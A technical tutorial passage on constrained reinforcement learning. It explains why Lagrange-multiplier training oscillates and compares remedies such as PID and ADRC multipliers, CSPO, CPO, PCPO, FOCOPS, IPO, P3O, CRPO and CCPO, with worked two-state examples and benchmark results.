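Reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2018, treats $r - \lambda c$ as the reward and trains a single critic on it. This requires one fewer network, but the critic's estimates go out of date whenever $\lambda$ changes. For the coin-tossing robot, the merged value of the dock is $9.5 - 5 \times 0.1 = 9$ at $\lambda = 5$ and 8.7 at $\lambda = 8$, and a single critic has to learn the new value from experience. With separate critics for reward and cost, the agent only has to redo the subtraction. Stooke and colleagues keep two critics because their multiplier can change quickly.

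RCPO updates its multiplier $\lambda$ more slowly than its policy. Its convergence proof relies on this difference in time scale, which keeps the reward nearly fixed while the policy adapts to it. Stooke and colleagues point out that training may therefore go through many policies that break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. Ding and colleagues add that proofs of this kind only describe the limit of infinite training, so they do not bound how slowly training converges or how far a finite run overshoots.

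In the two-state problem, separate time scales can even make things worse, because a slow multiplier gives a stochastic policy time to become the greedy one. If $\lambda$ stays at 1.98 for long enough, the policy reaches "always move", and if it stays at 2.03 for long enough, the policy reaches "always stay".

### Why the cost oscillates

Starting at the right answer does not help either. In state L, moving has a reward advantage of $q$ and a cost advantage of $q/2$, where $q$ is the probability of staying. At $\lambda = 2$ the combined advantage is therefore zero for every $q$. The network can represent the correct value, $q = 2/3$, but a small error in a gradient estimate will move $q$ off it, and the policy gradient will not correct this until the excess cost has changed $\lambda$. By the time $q$ has returned to 2/3, $\lambda$ is no longer 2, so $q$ overshoots.

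The multiplier $\lambda$ is a running sum of past violations, minus the amounts by which the cost fell below the limit. Control engineers call this integral control. The multiplier always lags behind the cost because the sum keeps growing for as long as the cost is above the limit. $\lambda$ peaks when the cost falls back to the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaked. Stooke and colleagues found this delay in the training curves of a simulated four-legged robot.

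They build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, which treats training as continuous motion. Writing $g = J_C - d$ for the excess cost, and treating the limit as a target to hit exactly, the policy parameters follow

$$\ddot\theta + A\,\dot\theta + \eta_\lambda\, g\,\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = -\nabla^2 J_R + \lambda \nabla^2 J_C$$

This equation has the same form as the one for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the cost towards the limit, and $A$ acts as friction. In the two-state problem, reward and cost are both linear in $q$, so $A$ is zero and the policy oscillates forever.

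Real training moves in discrete steps, which makes the circling slightly worse. If $q$ and $\lambda$ both follow their gradients with a step size of 0.4, each lap around the solution takes about 42 rounds and ends about 60% farther away than it began, until $q$ reaches 0 or 1. This assumes that both updates use the values from the start of the round. If the code updates $\lambda$ first and then uses the new value to update the policy, the laps stay about the same size.

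Training also oscillates with deep networks. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations or slow recovery from overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried, in which simulated robots pursue goals among hazards. Averaging over several runs can hide the problem. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit, the averaged curves looked stable, but in a single run the agent alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground.

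### A PID multiplier

If the multiplier reacts too late, one remedy is to let it react to the present cost as well as to the accumulated excess. Stooke and colleagues borrow the standard PID controller from engineering, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one:

$$\lambda_k = \big(K_P\, g_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D\,(J_{C,k} - J_{C,k-1})_+\big)_+, \qquad I_k = (I_{k-1} + g_k)_+$$

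The subscript + replaces negative values with zero, so the derivative term responds to a rising cost but not to a falling one. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary multiplier.

Adding a proportional term with $K_P = 0.03$ to the PPO-Lagrangian example would change the multipliers for the three costs from 1.2, 1.5 and 1.4 to 2.25, 1.95 and 1.25. The penalty would then be largest when the cost is highest and shrink as the cost falls.

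In the spring equation, the proportional term adds $K_P \nabla g \nabla g^\top$ to $A$, which can only increase the friction. This term now holds the two-state policy in place. If $q$ drops below 2/3, the cost rises above the limit, and $\lambda$ immediately rises above 2 and pushes $q$ back. The proportional term isn't enough by itself, because without the integral, $\lambda$ could only stay at 2 if the cost stayed above the limit by $2/K_P$.

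Raising $K_I$ also removed the oscillations in the Safety Gym experiments, but it reduced the reward because the multiplier swung so sharply that many updates optimised almost only reward or almost only cost. With a moderate $K_I$ and a proportional term, the multiplier held fairly steady and the agent could improve its reward in every round. In all four environments where Stooke and colleagues tested a range of settings, the proportional term reduced the total violation over training for every $K_I$ below 0.1. On a task with the four-legged robot, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

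Any multiplier rule also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the right $\lambda$ ten times larger, so every gain needs retuning. Stooke and colleagues address this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. With this change, learning on the task they show was nearly identical with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

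### ADRC

PID control has three gains to tune, and good values for one task may be poor for another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, replace it with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). They model the cost as $\ddot J_C = f - \lambda$, where $f$ stands for everything apart from the multiplier that affects the cost, such as noise and the policy's pursuit of reward. A small filter called an observer estimates $f$ from recent costs, and the multiplier cancels the estimate. (The paper prints the model with $+\lambda$, but its final update rule follows from $-\lambda$, which is also the sign that makes sense.)

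The second ingredient is a moving target. Instead of comparing the cost with $d$ from the start, ADRC compares it with a curve $r(t)$ that begins at the current cost and declines smoothly to $d$. If the cost starts level at 60, the limit is 25 and the tightening speed is 0.1, the target is about 51 after 10 time units and 32 after 30. Writing $e = J_C - r$, the full rule is

$$\lambda = (k_{ap} + \omega_o k_{ad})\,e + (k_{ad} + \omega_o)\,\dot e + \omega_o k_{ap}\!\int\! e\,dt \;-\; \ddot r$$

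Here $k_{ap}$ and $k_{ad}$ are gains, and $\omega_o$ sets how fast the observer adapts. The disturbance estimate has been absorbed into the gains, and with a constant target the rule is exactly a PID rule, although Zhang and colleagues describe the estimate as an addition to the three PID terms. The new parts are the moving target and a method for setting $\omega_o$ from how sharply the cost has been changing. Their ablation on a simulated racing car trained with PPO fits this reading. The cost exceeded the limit in 33% of training with the full method, 65% without the moving target, 54% without $\omega_o$, and 79% with PID.

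The abstract claims reductions of up to 74% in how often violations occur, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost. The main text does not name the baseline for these figures, but they match a comparison with PID on the racing-car task, using the best $k_{ap}$ from a test of three values. Across algorithms the gains vary widely. The table gives the percentage of training spent over the limit on two tasks:

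| Base algorithm | Task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | RacecarGoal | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | RacecarGoal | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG | RacecarGoal | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3 | RacecarGoal | 75 | 73 | 71 |
| PPO | CarPush | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| TRPO | CarPush | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| DDPG | CarPush | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| TD3 | CarPush | 81 | 70 | 41 |

TRPO is an on-policy predecessor of PPO, while DDPG and TD3 are off-policy actor-critic algorithms. ADRC performs best in every row, but its lead is only a few points for the two off-policy algorithms on RacecarGoal. Even in the best row, the agent spends more than a quarter of its training over the limit, so none of these controllers makes training itself safe.

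### CSPO

Constraint-sensitive policy optimisation (CSPO) leaves the $\lambda$ update unchanged and adds a temporary extra penalty while the cost is over the limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) starts from the shortest parameter step that would bring the cost back to the limit if the cost were locally linear. This step goes down the cost gradient and has length $g/\lVert\nabla g\rVert$, where $g$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, so the step is longer when the cost responds weakly to the parameters.

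Covering the whole distance at once would be risky with noisy gradients, so CSPO aims for a fraction $\alpha$ of it. This gives an effective multiplier of

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{[g]_+}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

with a tiny $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero. In the two-state problem at $q = 0.5$, the excess cost is 0.0625 and the slope is 0.375, so with $\alpha = 0.3$ the multiplier rises by about 0.13. A gradient step of size 1 on the extra penalty then moves $q$ by 0.05, which is 30% of the way to 2/3. The extra term is zero whenever the policy is within the limit, so it doesn't change which policies satisfy the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum.

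The formal guarantee is local. A small enough update step reduces the violation if the violation is already larger than roughly $\delta/\alpha$, where $\delta$ is the product of bounds on the sizes of the reward and cost gradients. The guarantee does not cover smaller violations, and it does not ensure that the policy will reach the limit or stay there. In the two-state problem with $q$ itself as the parameter, $\delta$ is 0.28 and the largest possible violation is 0.25, so the guarantee covers no policy, even at $\alpha = 1$, though CSPO may still work well there.

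Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per task. CSPO finished within the limit on all nine and had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian on eight. The exception was CarGoal, where PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit with a cost of 26.8. Several of the differences in return are small compared with the uncertainty. For example, on the running robot Ant, CSPO's return was 3,232 ± 85 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 3,134 ± 92.

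CSPO also beat PID on eight tasks, and PID scored very poorly on the navigation tasks. On PointGoal it earned 6.4, against 21.8 for PPO-Lagrangian and 23.8 for CSPO. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Stooke and colleagues, who tuned their gains by hand, and suggests that PID gains do not transfer well between set-ups. CSPO also needs some tuning, as the reported results use $\alpha = 0.85$ for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. It also depends on a good estimate of the cost gradient, which is hard to get when costs are rare.

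### Guarantees about averages

Convergence proofs for the plain two-update scheme usually concern an average over training. One example is natural policy gradient primal-dual (NPG-PD), which a different team led by Ding published in 2020. It pairs an ordinary multiplier update with a policy gradient that measures steps by how much they change the action probabilities. Guarantees of this type show that the first of these quantities shrinks as the number of rounds $T$ grows, but not the second:

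$$\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J_C(\pi_t) - d\big)\Big]_+ \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J_C(\pi_t) - d\big]_+$$

In the first expression, a policy under the limit can offset one over it, which Müller and colleagues (2024) call error cancellation. The three-round cycle in the two-state problem had costs of 0.75, 0.375 and 0.375 with a limit of 0.5. For this cycle, the first expression is exactly zero, while the second is 0.083 however long training continues.

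Cancellation is harmless when the constraint limits energy use, but driving cautiously one day does not undo a crash the day before. An average is also weak evidence about the policy the designer will deploy, which is normally the last one.

A stronger guarantee, called last-iterate convergence, applies to the last policy. It requires the sequence of policies to approach an optimal one, so the oscillations have to die out.

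### Making the last policy converge

Ding and colleagues give two methods that achieve this while updating the policy and the multiplier together with the same step size. The first, regularised policy gradient primal-dual (RPG-PD), adds friction directly to the Lagrangian:

$$L_\tau(\pi, \lambda) = L(\pi, \lambda) + \tau\Big(\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\Big)$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are, and $\tau$ is a small weight. The policy maximises $L_\tau$, so the entropy term pulls it towards random choices. The multiplier minimises $L_\tau$, so the other term pulls $\lambda$ towards zero:

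$$\lambda_{t+1} = \big[(1 - \eta\tau)\lambda_t + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_t) - d)\big]_+$$

The full method also keeps $\lambda$ below an upper bound and every action probability above a small minimum. The extra terms ensure exactly one equilibrium, and the policy and multiplier spiral towards it.

However, the update above settles on a policy slightly over the limit, because the excess cost equals $\tau\lambda$ at equilibrium. With $\tau = 0.01$ in the two-state problem, the policy stays with probability 0.61 instead of 0.67 and has a cost of 0.52. Ding and colleagues fix this by training with a stricter limit than the real one. Here, a training limit of 0.47 would bring the cost to 0.49.

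The proof, like the one for zero duality gap, requires Slater's condition. RPG-PD needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^6$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, to get within $\epsilon$ of the optimum in both reward and cost, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound by 64. The result extends to policies built from learned features only if the errors in the estimated values are on the order of $\epsilon^8$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ that is $10^{-8}$, far smaller than the error achievable with a trained critic. These rates are best read as evidence that the method removes the cycling rather than as predictions of training time.

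The second approach, optimism, adds to each gradient its change since the last step. In ReLOAD, Moskovitz and colleagues replace the current gradient $\nabla_k$ with $2\nabla_k - \nabla_{k-1}$. If the gradient has been turning, this extrapolates the turn and bends the path inwards. In the two-state problem with a step size of 0.4, each lap then ends about 38% closer to the solution than it began, whereas with ordinary gradients it ended 60% farther away.

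Moskovitz and colleagues show that if only the multiplier is made optimistic and the reinforcement learning algorithm is left unchanged, the policy and multiplier can still cycle in some problems. An optimistic multiplier update is the same as adding a PID proportional term with $K_P = K_I$, provided that $\lambda$ stays above zero. In the two-state problem with simultaneous updates, this term is just about enough to cancel the outward spiral, and a larger $K_P$ turns it inwards. Stooke and colleagues used values of 0.25 and 1 for $K_P$, mostly with a much smaller $K_I$, so their success doesn't contradict the failure Moskovitz and colleagues found.

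ReLOAD's convergence proof applies to occupancy measures, for which the Lagrangian is linear. It does not cover the practical version, which updates a policy. The second method of Ding and colleagues, optimistic policy gradient primal-dual (OPG-PD), has a convergence proof for policies. The bound on its distance from the set of solutions shrinks by a constant factor each round, though the factor depends on the problem and can be very close to 1.

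Besides Slater's condition, OPG-PD's convergence proof assumes that all optimal policies have the same state-visit frequencies and that every state has some chance of being the starting state. The two-state problem satisfies both assumptions. The warehouse task violates the second because the robot always starts at the dock. Most robot tasks would violate it for the same reason, although OPG-PD may still converge on them.

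In a small computational test, Ding and colleagues compared their two methods, RPG-PD and OPG-PD, with NPG-PD and PID. NPG-PD oscillated, and its final policy violated the constraint. OPG-PD reached the highest reward with almost no oscillation, and RPG-PD settled at a slightly lower reward because of its regularisation. PID also barely oscillated but ended with a much lower reward. All four methods used the same step size, so the comparison may be unfair to PID.

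The evidence for deep networks is purely experimental. ReLOAD stores a copy of the previous value network so it can compute the current and previous values on the same batch of experience. Moskovitz and colleagues tested it on five simulated control tasks, chosen because standard agents oscillate on them. It finished with a higher average score, measured as reward minus a weighted penalty for violations, than the ordinary multiplier or PID. On the walking task with a height limit, the ordinary agent typically ended training lying down or walking at full height, while the ReLOAD agent learned to walk on its knees. Agents whose multiplier was fixed at its estimated optimum also scored lower than ReLOAD, as expected from the scalarisation fallacy.

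## How do policy-gradient methods keep each update within the constraint?

An adaptive multiplier rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit. Another group of policy-based methods estimates the cost of the next policy before the agent runs it, and picks an update that should keep this cost within the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known of these methods, CPO, and a bound on how far an update can exceed the limit. The bound is too loose to guarantee safety, though CPO usually stays much closer to the limit than the bound implies.

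### Estimating the cost of the next policy

The cost of a new policy $\pi'$ follows exactly from the cost advantages of the current policy $\pi$:

$$J_C(\pi') = J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

Here $d^{\pi'}$ is the share of discounted time that $\pi'$ spends in each state. These shares are unknown because the agent has not run $\pi'$ yet, so CPO instead uses the states that the current policy visited.

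Suppose a robot turns left at a junction with probability $p$. It reaches a second junction only if it turns left at the first, and there it turns left again with probability $p$, which causes a collision. Ignoring discounting, the expected cost is $p^2$, or 0.01 at $p = 0.1$. If $p$ rises to 0.3, the true cost is 0.09, but the estimate based on states visited under the old policy is 0.05. The estimate includes the extra left turns at each junction but does not account for the robot reaching the second junction three times as often.

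Achiam and colleagues bound this error:

$$J_C(\pi') \le J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big] + \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big]$$

$D_{TV}$ is half the total change in action probabilities in a state, which is 0.2 at each junction. $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. The proof bounds the shift in the states visited by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average change in action probabilities, then multiplies the shift by $\epsilon_C$. A matching lower bound limits how far the reward can fall below its estimate. In the two-state problem $\gamma$ is 0, so the error term is zero and the estimate is exact.

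### The trust region and its worst case

An agent could include the error terms in every update. In theory its reward would then never fall and its cost would never exceed the limit, but with $\gamma$ close to 1 the steps would be tiny. CPO leaves the error terms out and caps the size of the change instead:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_R^{\pi_k}\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}\big] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k) \le \delta$$

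$\bar D_{KL}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities differ. The policies that satisfy the cap form the trust region, an idea in CPO that comes from TRPO. In the junction example, $\delta = 0.01$ stops $p$ at about 0.145, where the cost estimate is off by only 0.002.

The worst case is much larger. If the agent solves this problem exactly, then

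$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, the last term is $0.141 \times 0.99 \times 0.1 / 0.0001 \approx 140$. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so the bound does not exclude any policy. Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$ in their experiments, with cost limits between 0.1 and 10. At that $\gamma$, the same $\epsilon_C$ gives a last term of 563, while the maximum discounted cost is 200.

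Reducing the excess to 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$ would require $\delta$ to be about 20,000 times smaller if $\epsilon_C$ stayed the same, but $\epsilon_C$ would also shrink, so the true factor is lower. The same expression, with the reward advantage in place of the cost advantage, bounds how much one update can reduce the reward. I would treat these bounds as a reason to keep updates small rather than as a safety certificate.

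### Solving for the update

For a neural network, even this problem is too hard to solve exactly. CPO approximates the reward and cost with straight lines and the KL divergence with a quadratic. If $x$ is the change in the parameters, $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, and $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$, the problem becomes

$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12 x^\top H x \le \delta$$

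The Fisher information matrix $H$ measures how strongly changes in the parameters affect the action probabilities. The solution has the form

$$x = \frac{1}{\beta} H^{-1}(g - \lambda b)$$

The bracket is the gradient of the Lagrangian, with $\lambda$ as the multiplier, and $\beta$ scales the step to fit the trust region. Writing $\langle u,v\rangle$ for $u^\top H^{-1}v$, the values when both constraints bind are

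$$\lambda = \frac{\langle g,b\rangle + \beta c}{\langle b,b\rangle}, \qquad \beta = \sqrt{\frac{\langle g,g\rangle - \langle g,b\rangle^2/\langle b,b\rangle}{2\delta - c^2/\langle b,b\rangle}}$$

PPO-Lagrangian carries its multiplier over from round to round, whereas CPO computes a new one for each update.

Suppose a policy has two parameters. Raising either one by a unit adds 1 to the reward, and raising the first also adds 1 to the cost. If $H$ is the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.005$, the trust region is a circle of radius 0.1. When the cost is 0.06 below the limit, the best step for reward alone raises each parameter by 0.071, which puts the cost over the limit. CPO instead raises them by 0.06 and 0.08, with $\lambda = 0.25$. When the cost is already 0.06 over the limit, $\lambda$ is 1.75 and CPO changes the parameters by −0.06 and 0.08, which removes the excess and still improves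 the reward.

If the cost is 0.15 over the limit, no step in the trust region is long enough to remove the excess. CPO then takes a recovery step that ignores the reward and reduces the cost as much as the trust region allows:

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{\langle b,b\rangle}}\; H^{-1} b$$

This lowers the first parameter by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the next update starts 0.05 over the limit.

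Finally, a backtracking line search recomputes the estimated cost and KL divergence at the proposed parameters and shortens the step until both are acceptable. This check reuses the batch of episodes that produced the step. It catches errors from the linear approximation, but not errors that arise because the new policy will visit different states or because the batch had unusually low costs by chance.

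With exact gradients, CPO solves the two-state problem without oscillating. At $q = 2/3$ it computes $\lambda = 2$ and a step of zero, so the policy stays where it is.

### Where practice departs from the theorem

The theorem assumes exact advantages and an exact solution. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, list three sources of error in CPO: sampling, the approximations of the objective and constraints, and the conjugate gradient method, which avoids inverting $H$ directly but gives only an approximate answer. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that CPO's estimates match the true reward and cost in value and slope at the current policy, but may be inaccurate farther away.

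Sampling error depends on the task. When Achiam and colleagues trained a point-shaped robot to collect apples and avoid bombs, each batch had about 3,300 short episodes, enough to estimate a rate of 0.1 bombs per episode to within about 0.005. Batches for their simulated humanoid had only 50 episodes.

The advantages also depend on a learned cost critic. Achiam and colleagues used generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which blends observed costs with the critic's predictions according to a parameter between 0 and 1. With the parameter at 1, GAE relies on observed costs throughout. The estimated cost gradients for the more complex robots were then much too large, and the agents took unsafe steps. The theorem does not cover such estimation errors. A setting of 0.5 worked best, though 0.92 was nearly as good.

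Achiam and colleagues therefore added a safety margin in most of their tasks. A second network predicts the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and they add this prediction to the cost. The margin also gives the agent a signal before it enters an unsafe state. The true cost stayed almost entirely within the limit with the margin and went only slightly over without it.

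In experiments, CPO held the cost near the limit for all three simulated robots, whereas an ordinary Lagrange multiplier with the same trust region often corrected too much or too little. Fixed penalties did badly. With a penalty weight of 1, a four-legged robot rewarded for running in a circle ignored the safe area. With a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

### PCPO

CPO needs a separate recovery rule because its problem sometimes has no solution. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid this by splitting the update in two. PCPO first takes a full trust-region step $x_R$ for reward alone, and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the approximate cost constraint:

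$$x_R = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{\langle g,g\rangle}}\,H^{-1}g, \qquad x = x_R - \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{b^\top x_R + c}{b^\top L^{-1} b}\right) L^{-1} b$$

Setting $L = H$ measures distance by KL divergence, and setting $L$ to the identity measures it in the parameters. The two choices can converge to different policies. In the two-parameter example they coincide:

| Cost relative to limit | CPO step | PCPO step |
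|---|---|---|
| 0.06 below | (0.06, 0.08) | (0.06, 0.071) |
| at the limit | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.071) |
| 0.06 above | (−0.06, 0.08) | (−0.06, 0.071) |
| 0.15 above | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.15, 0.071) |

PCPO gains less reward in the first three rows because part of its step is in a direction that the projection then cancels. In the last row, it removes the whole excess at once, but the step is 66% longer than the trust region allows. PCPO's worst-case bound matches CPO's when the current policy is within the limit. Otherwise, it accounts for the longer step by replacing $\delta$ with $\delta + c^2/(2\langle b,b\rangle)$, so it gets worse as the violation grows. Belouadah and colleagues point out that PCPO enforces the constraint only after the reward step.

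Yang and colleagues report that PCPO had 3.5 times fewer violations and earned about 15% more reward than earlier methods on two robot tasks and two traffic-control tasks. But Zhang, Vuong and Ross say that PCPO does not consistently outperform CPO. PCPO also keeps the matrix $H$, so it still needs conjugate gradients.

### First-order methods: FOCOPS and CUP

Zhang, Vuong and Ross remove $H$ by first ignoring the network. If the agent could set every action probability freely, the solution to CPO's problem would be

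$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z(s)}\exp\!\left(\frac{A_R(s,a) - \lambda A_C(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Their method, FOCOPS, then trains the network to imitate $\pi^*$ with ordinary gradient steps, and skips sampled states where the policy has already moved too far.

For the warehouse robot that chooses its route by coin toss, with $\lambda = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, the combined advantages are 0.2 for the shortcut and −0.2 for the detour, so the target probability of the shortcut is 0.60. Raising $\lambda$ to 8 lowers that probability to 0.35.

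In theory, solving a second optimisation problem gives $\lambda$ and $\beta$, and $\pi^*$ then satisfies CPO's worst-case bound. Solving that problem requires computing $Z(s)$, which is impractical with many or continuous actions. FOCOPS instead uses a fixed, tuned $\beta$ and updates $\lambda$ during training with the same rule as PPO-Lagrangian, capping it at $\lambda_{\max}$.

This gives up CPO's main advantage over PPO-Lagrangian, because the multiplier can again lag behind the cost. The worst-case bound also no longer applies to the practical algorithm. But the method is much simpler to implement, and Zhang, Vuong and Ross report that it earned higher rewards than CPO on simulated locomotion tasks while approximately satisfying the constraints. They also found that the choice of $\lambda_{\max}$ made little difference.

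CUP combines first-order training with projection. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, object that CPO and PCPO have no theory for the error of their linear and quadratic approximations. CUP uses the original estimates of reward and cost instead of approximating them. It first improves the reward, with a penalty on distance from the old policy, and then uses gradient steps to find the nearest policy whose estimated cost is within the limit.

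CUP's theoretical contribution is a bound for advantages computed with GAE. CPO uses GAE in practice, but its theorem covers only the special case where the GAE parameter is 0. For any higher setting, the error term in CUP's bound grows with the number of states, so it is infinite for a robot with continuous sensor readings. The bound explains why the estimates are reasonable, but it provides no numerical guarantee for such a robot.

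### Barriers and exact penalties: IPO and P3O

A simpler approach puts the limit into the objective in a way that does not need an adaptive multiplier. Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), from 2020, adds a logarithmic barrier to PPO's objective:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\log\big(d - J_C(\pi)\big)$$

The barrier falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, which pushes the policy back before it crosses the limit. In the two-state problem with $t = 20$, the best policy stays with probability 0.73, has a cost of 0.475 and earns 0.45 instead of 0.5. This shortfall of 0.05 equals $1/t$, and for a convex problem with $m$ constraints the shortfall is at most $m/t$.

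A larger $t$ reduces the loss but makes IPO's barrier steeper near the limit, where a small error in the estimated cost can cause a large change in the gradient. The logarithm is also undefined once the cost reaches the limit, so IPO needs a starting policy within the limit, and a noisy estimate can break the update even when the policy is safe.

Penalised proximal policy optimisation (P3O), from 2022, charges only for the excess:

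$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) - \kappa\,\big[J_C(\pi) - d\big]_+$$

Although the weight $\kappa$ is fixed, this objective avoids the scalarisation fallacy because it does not reward reducing cost below the limit. In the two-state problem with $\kappa = 3$, the objective is $0.25 + 0.375q$ when $q$ is below 2/3 and $1 - 0.75q$ when it is above, so the only maximum is at $q = 2/3$, the right policy. With $\kappa = 1$ the maximum is at "always move". The penalty weight must exceed the optimal multiplier, here 2, which the designer does not know in advance. The gradient also changes sign abruptly at the limit, so finite steps jump back and forth across it.

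### Switching between reward and cost: CRPO

Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO), which Xu, Liang and Lan introduced in 2021, uses either the reward gradient or the cost gradient for each update. If the estimated cost is at most the limit $d$ plus a small tolerance, the agent takes an ordinary step to increase reward. Otherwise it takes a step to reduce cost.

In the two-state problem with a step size of 0.1 and no tolerance, $q$ can cycle through 0.7, 0.625 and 0.6625, with costs of 0.488, 0.516 and 0.502. The policy doesn't settle, but $q$ stays close to 2/3, and smaller steps keep it closer.

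For problems small enough to store a separate parameter for each state and action, CRPO's loss of reward and constraint violation both provably shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ updates if the estimates are accurate enough, so halving either one takes four times as many updates. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from the rounds in which the agent took a reward step, not to the last policy. In practice, when the reward and cost gradients conflict, a reward step can undo much of the preceding cost step, which slows progress.

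### CCPO and finite-step guarantees

A recent method tries to avoid this conflict by improving reward and safety in the same step. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, call it cone-constrained policy optimisation (CCPO). It replaces expected cost with a risk score $F$ between 0 and 1:

$$F^\pi(s) = u(s) + \gamma\,(1 - u(s))\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[F^\pi(s')\big]$$

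Here $u(s)$ is 0 in a safe state and rises towards 1 as the violation gets worse. If $u$ could only be 0 or 1, a violation that is certain to occur in ten steps would give a score of $0.99^{10} = 0.90$. The score is zero only if the policy never reaches an unsafe state, so CCPO aims to enforce a state-wise constraint.

Let $g_R$ be the direction that increases reward fastest and $g_F$ the direction that reduces risk fastest. They conflict if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. CCPO then removes from each direction the part that opposes the other, and adds the results with positive weights:

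$$g_R^+ = g_R - \frac{g_R^\top g_F}{\lVert g_F\rVert^2}\,g_F, \qquad g_F^+ = g_F - \frac{g_F^\top g_R}{\lVert g_R\rVert^2}\,g_R, \qquad x = \eta\,\frac{\lVert g_F\rVert\, g_R^+ + \lVert g_R\rVert\, g_F^+}{\lVert g_R\rVert + \lVert g_F\rVert}$$

The positive combinations of $g_R^+$ and $g_F^+$ form the cone in the method's name. In the two-parameter example, using cost as the measure of risk, a step of length 0.1 would change the parameters by −0.038 and 0.092, which raises the reward and lowers the cost. CCPO does not use a cost limit, so the step is the same whether the cost is above or below the limit.

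Hao and colleagues prove that a conflicting update of this form always increases reward and decreases risk if the step size $\eta$ is below $1/(2L)$, where $L$ bounds how fast either gradient can change. This guarantee is stronger than CPO's bound, which allows an update to make both reward and cost worse. They also prove that, after a finite number of updates, the risk comes within a chosen tolerance of the lowest level the network can reach and stays there. The policy then reaches a point where it can hardly improve one objective without worsening the other.

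The theorems make the strong assumptions that the environment is deterministic and the gradients are exact. The second theorem also requires the risk gradient to stay large whenever the risk is well above its minimum, and its permitted step size shrinks with the square of the risk tolerance. For sampled gradients, Hao and colleagues assume that the errors vanish with enough data, but they do not show how large the errors can be before the guarantee fails.

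The theorem about single updates also excludes gradients that point in exactly opposite directions. Gradients oppose each other this way at a constrained optimum where the limit binds, and at every conflict when there is only one parameter, as in the two-state problem. As the angle approaches 180 degrees, the guaranteed gains fall towards zero, and CCPO eventually follows the risk direction alone. If the risk is cost, CCPO would therefore move the two-state policy to "always stay", which earns only half the reward that the limit allows.

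Hao and colleagues first tested CCPO on a simulated car that must brake before an obstacle. The car stopped in time from all 15 starting states, with a control cost averaging 1.05% above the optimum. With CPO, the car also stopped in time, but the control cost averaged 39% above the optimum. CUP and P3O failed from at least one starting state. The next table gives results from two simulated navigation tasks, averaged over five runs near the end of training. PCRPO is a later method related to CRPO that switches less abruptly and projects conflicting gradients.

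| Method | PointGoal: violation rate (%) | PointGoal: return | CarGoal: violation rate (%) | CarGoal: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 50.2 | 22.4 | 46.9 | 12.7 |
| FOCOPS | 61.8 | 9.2 | 62.4 | 13.1 |
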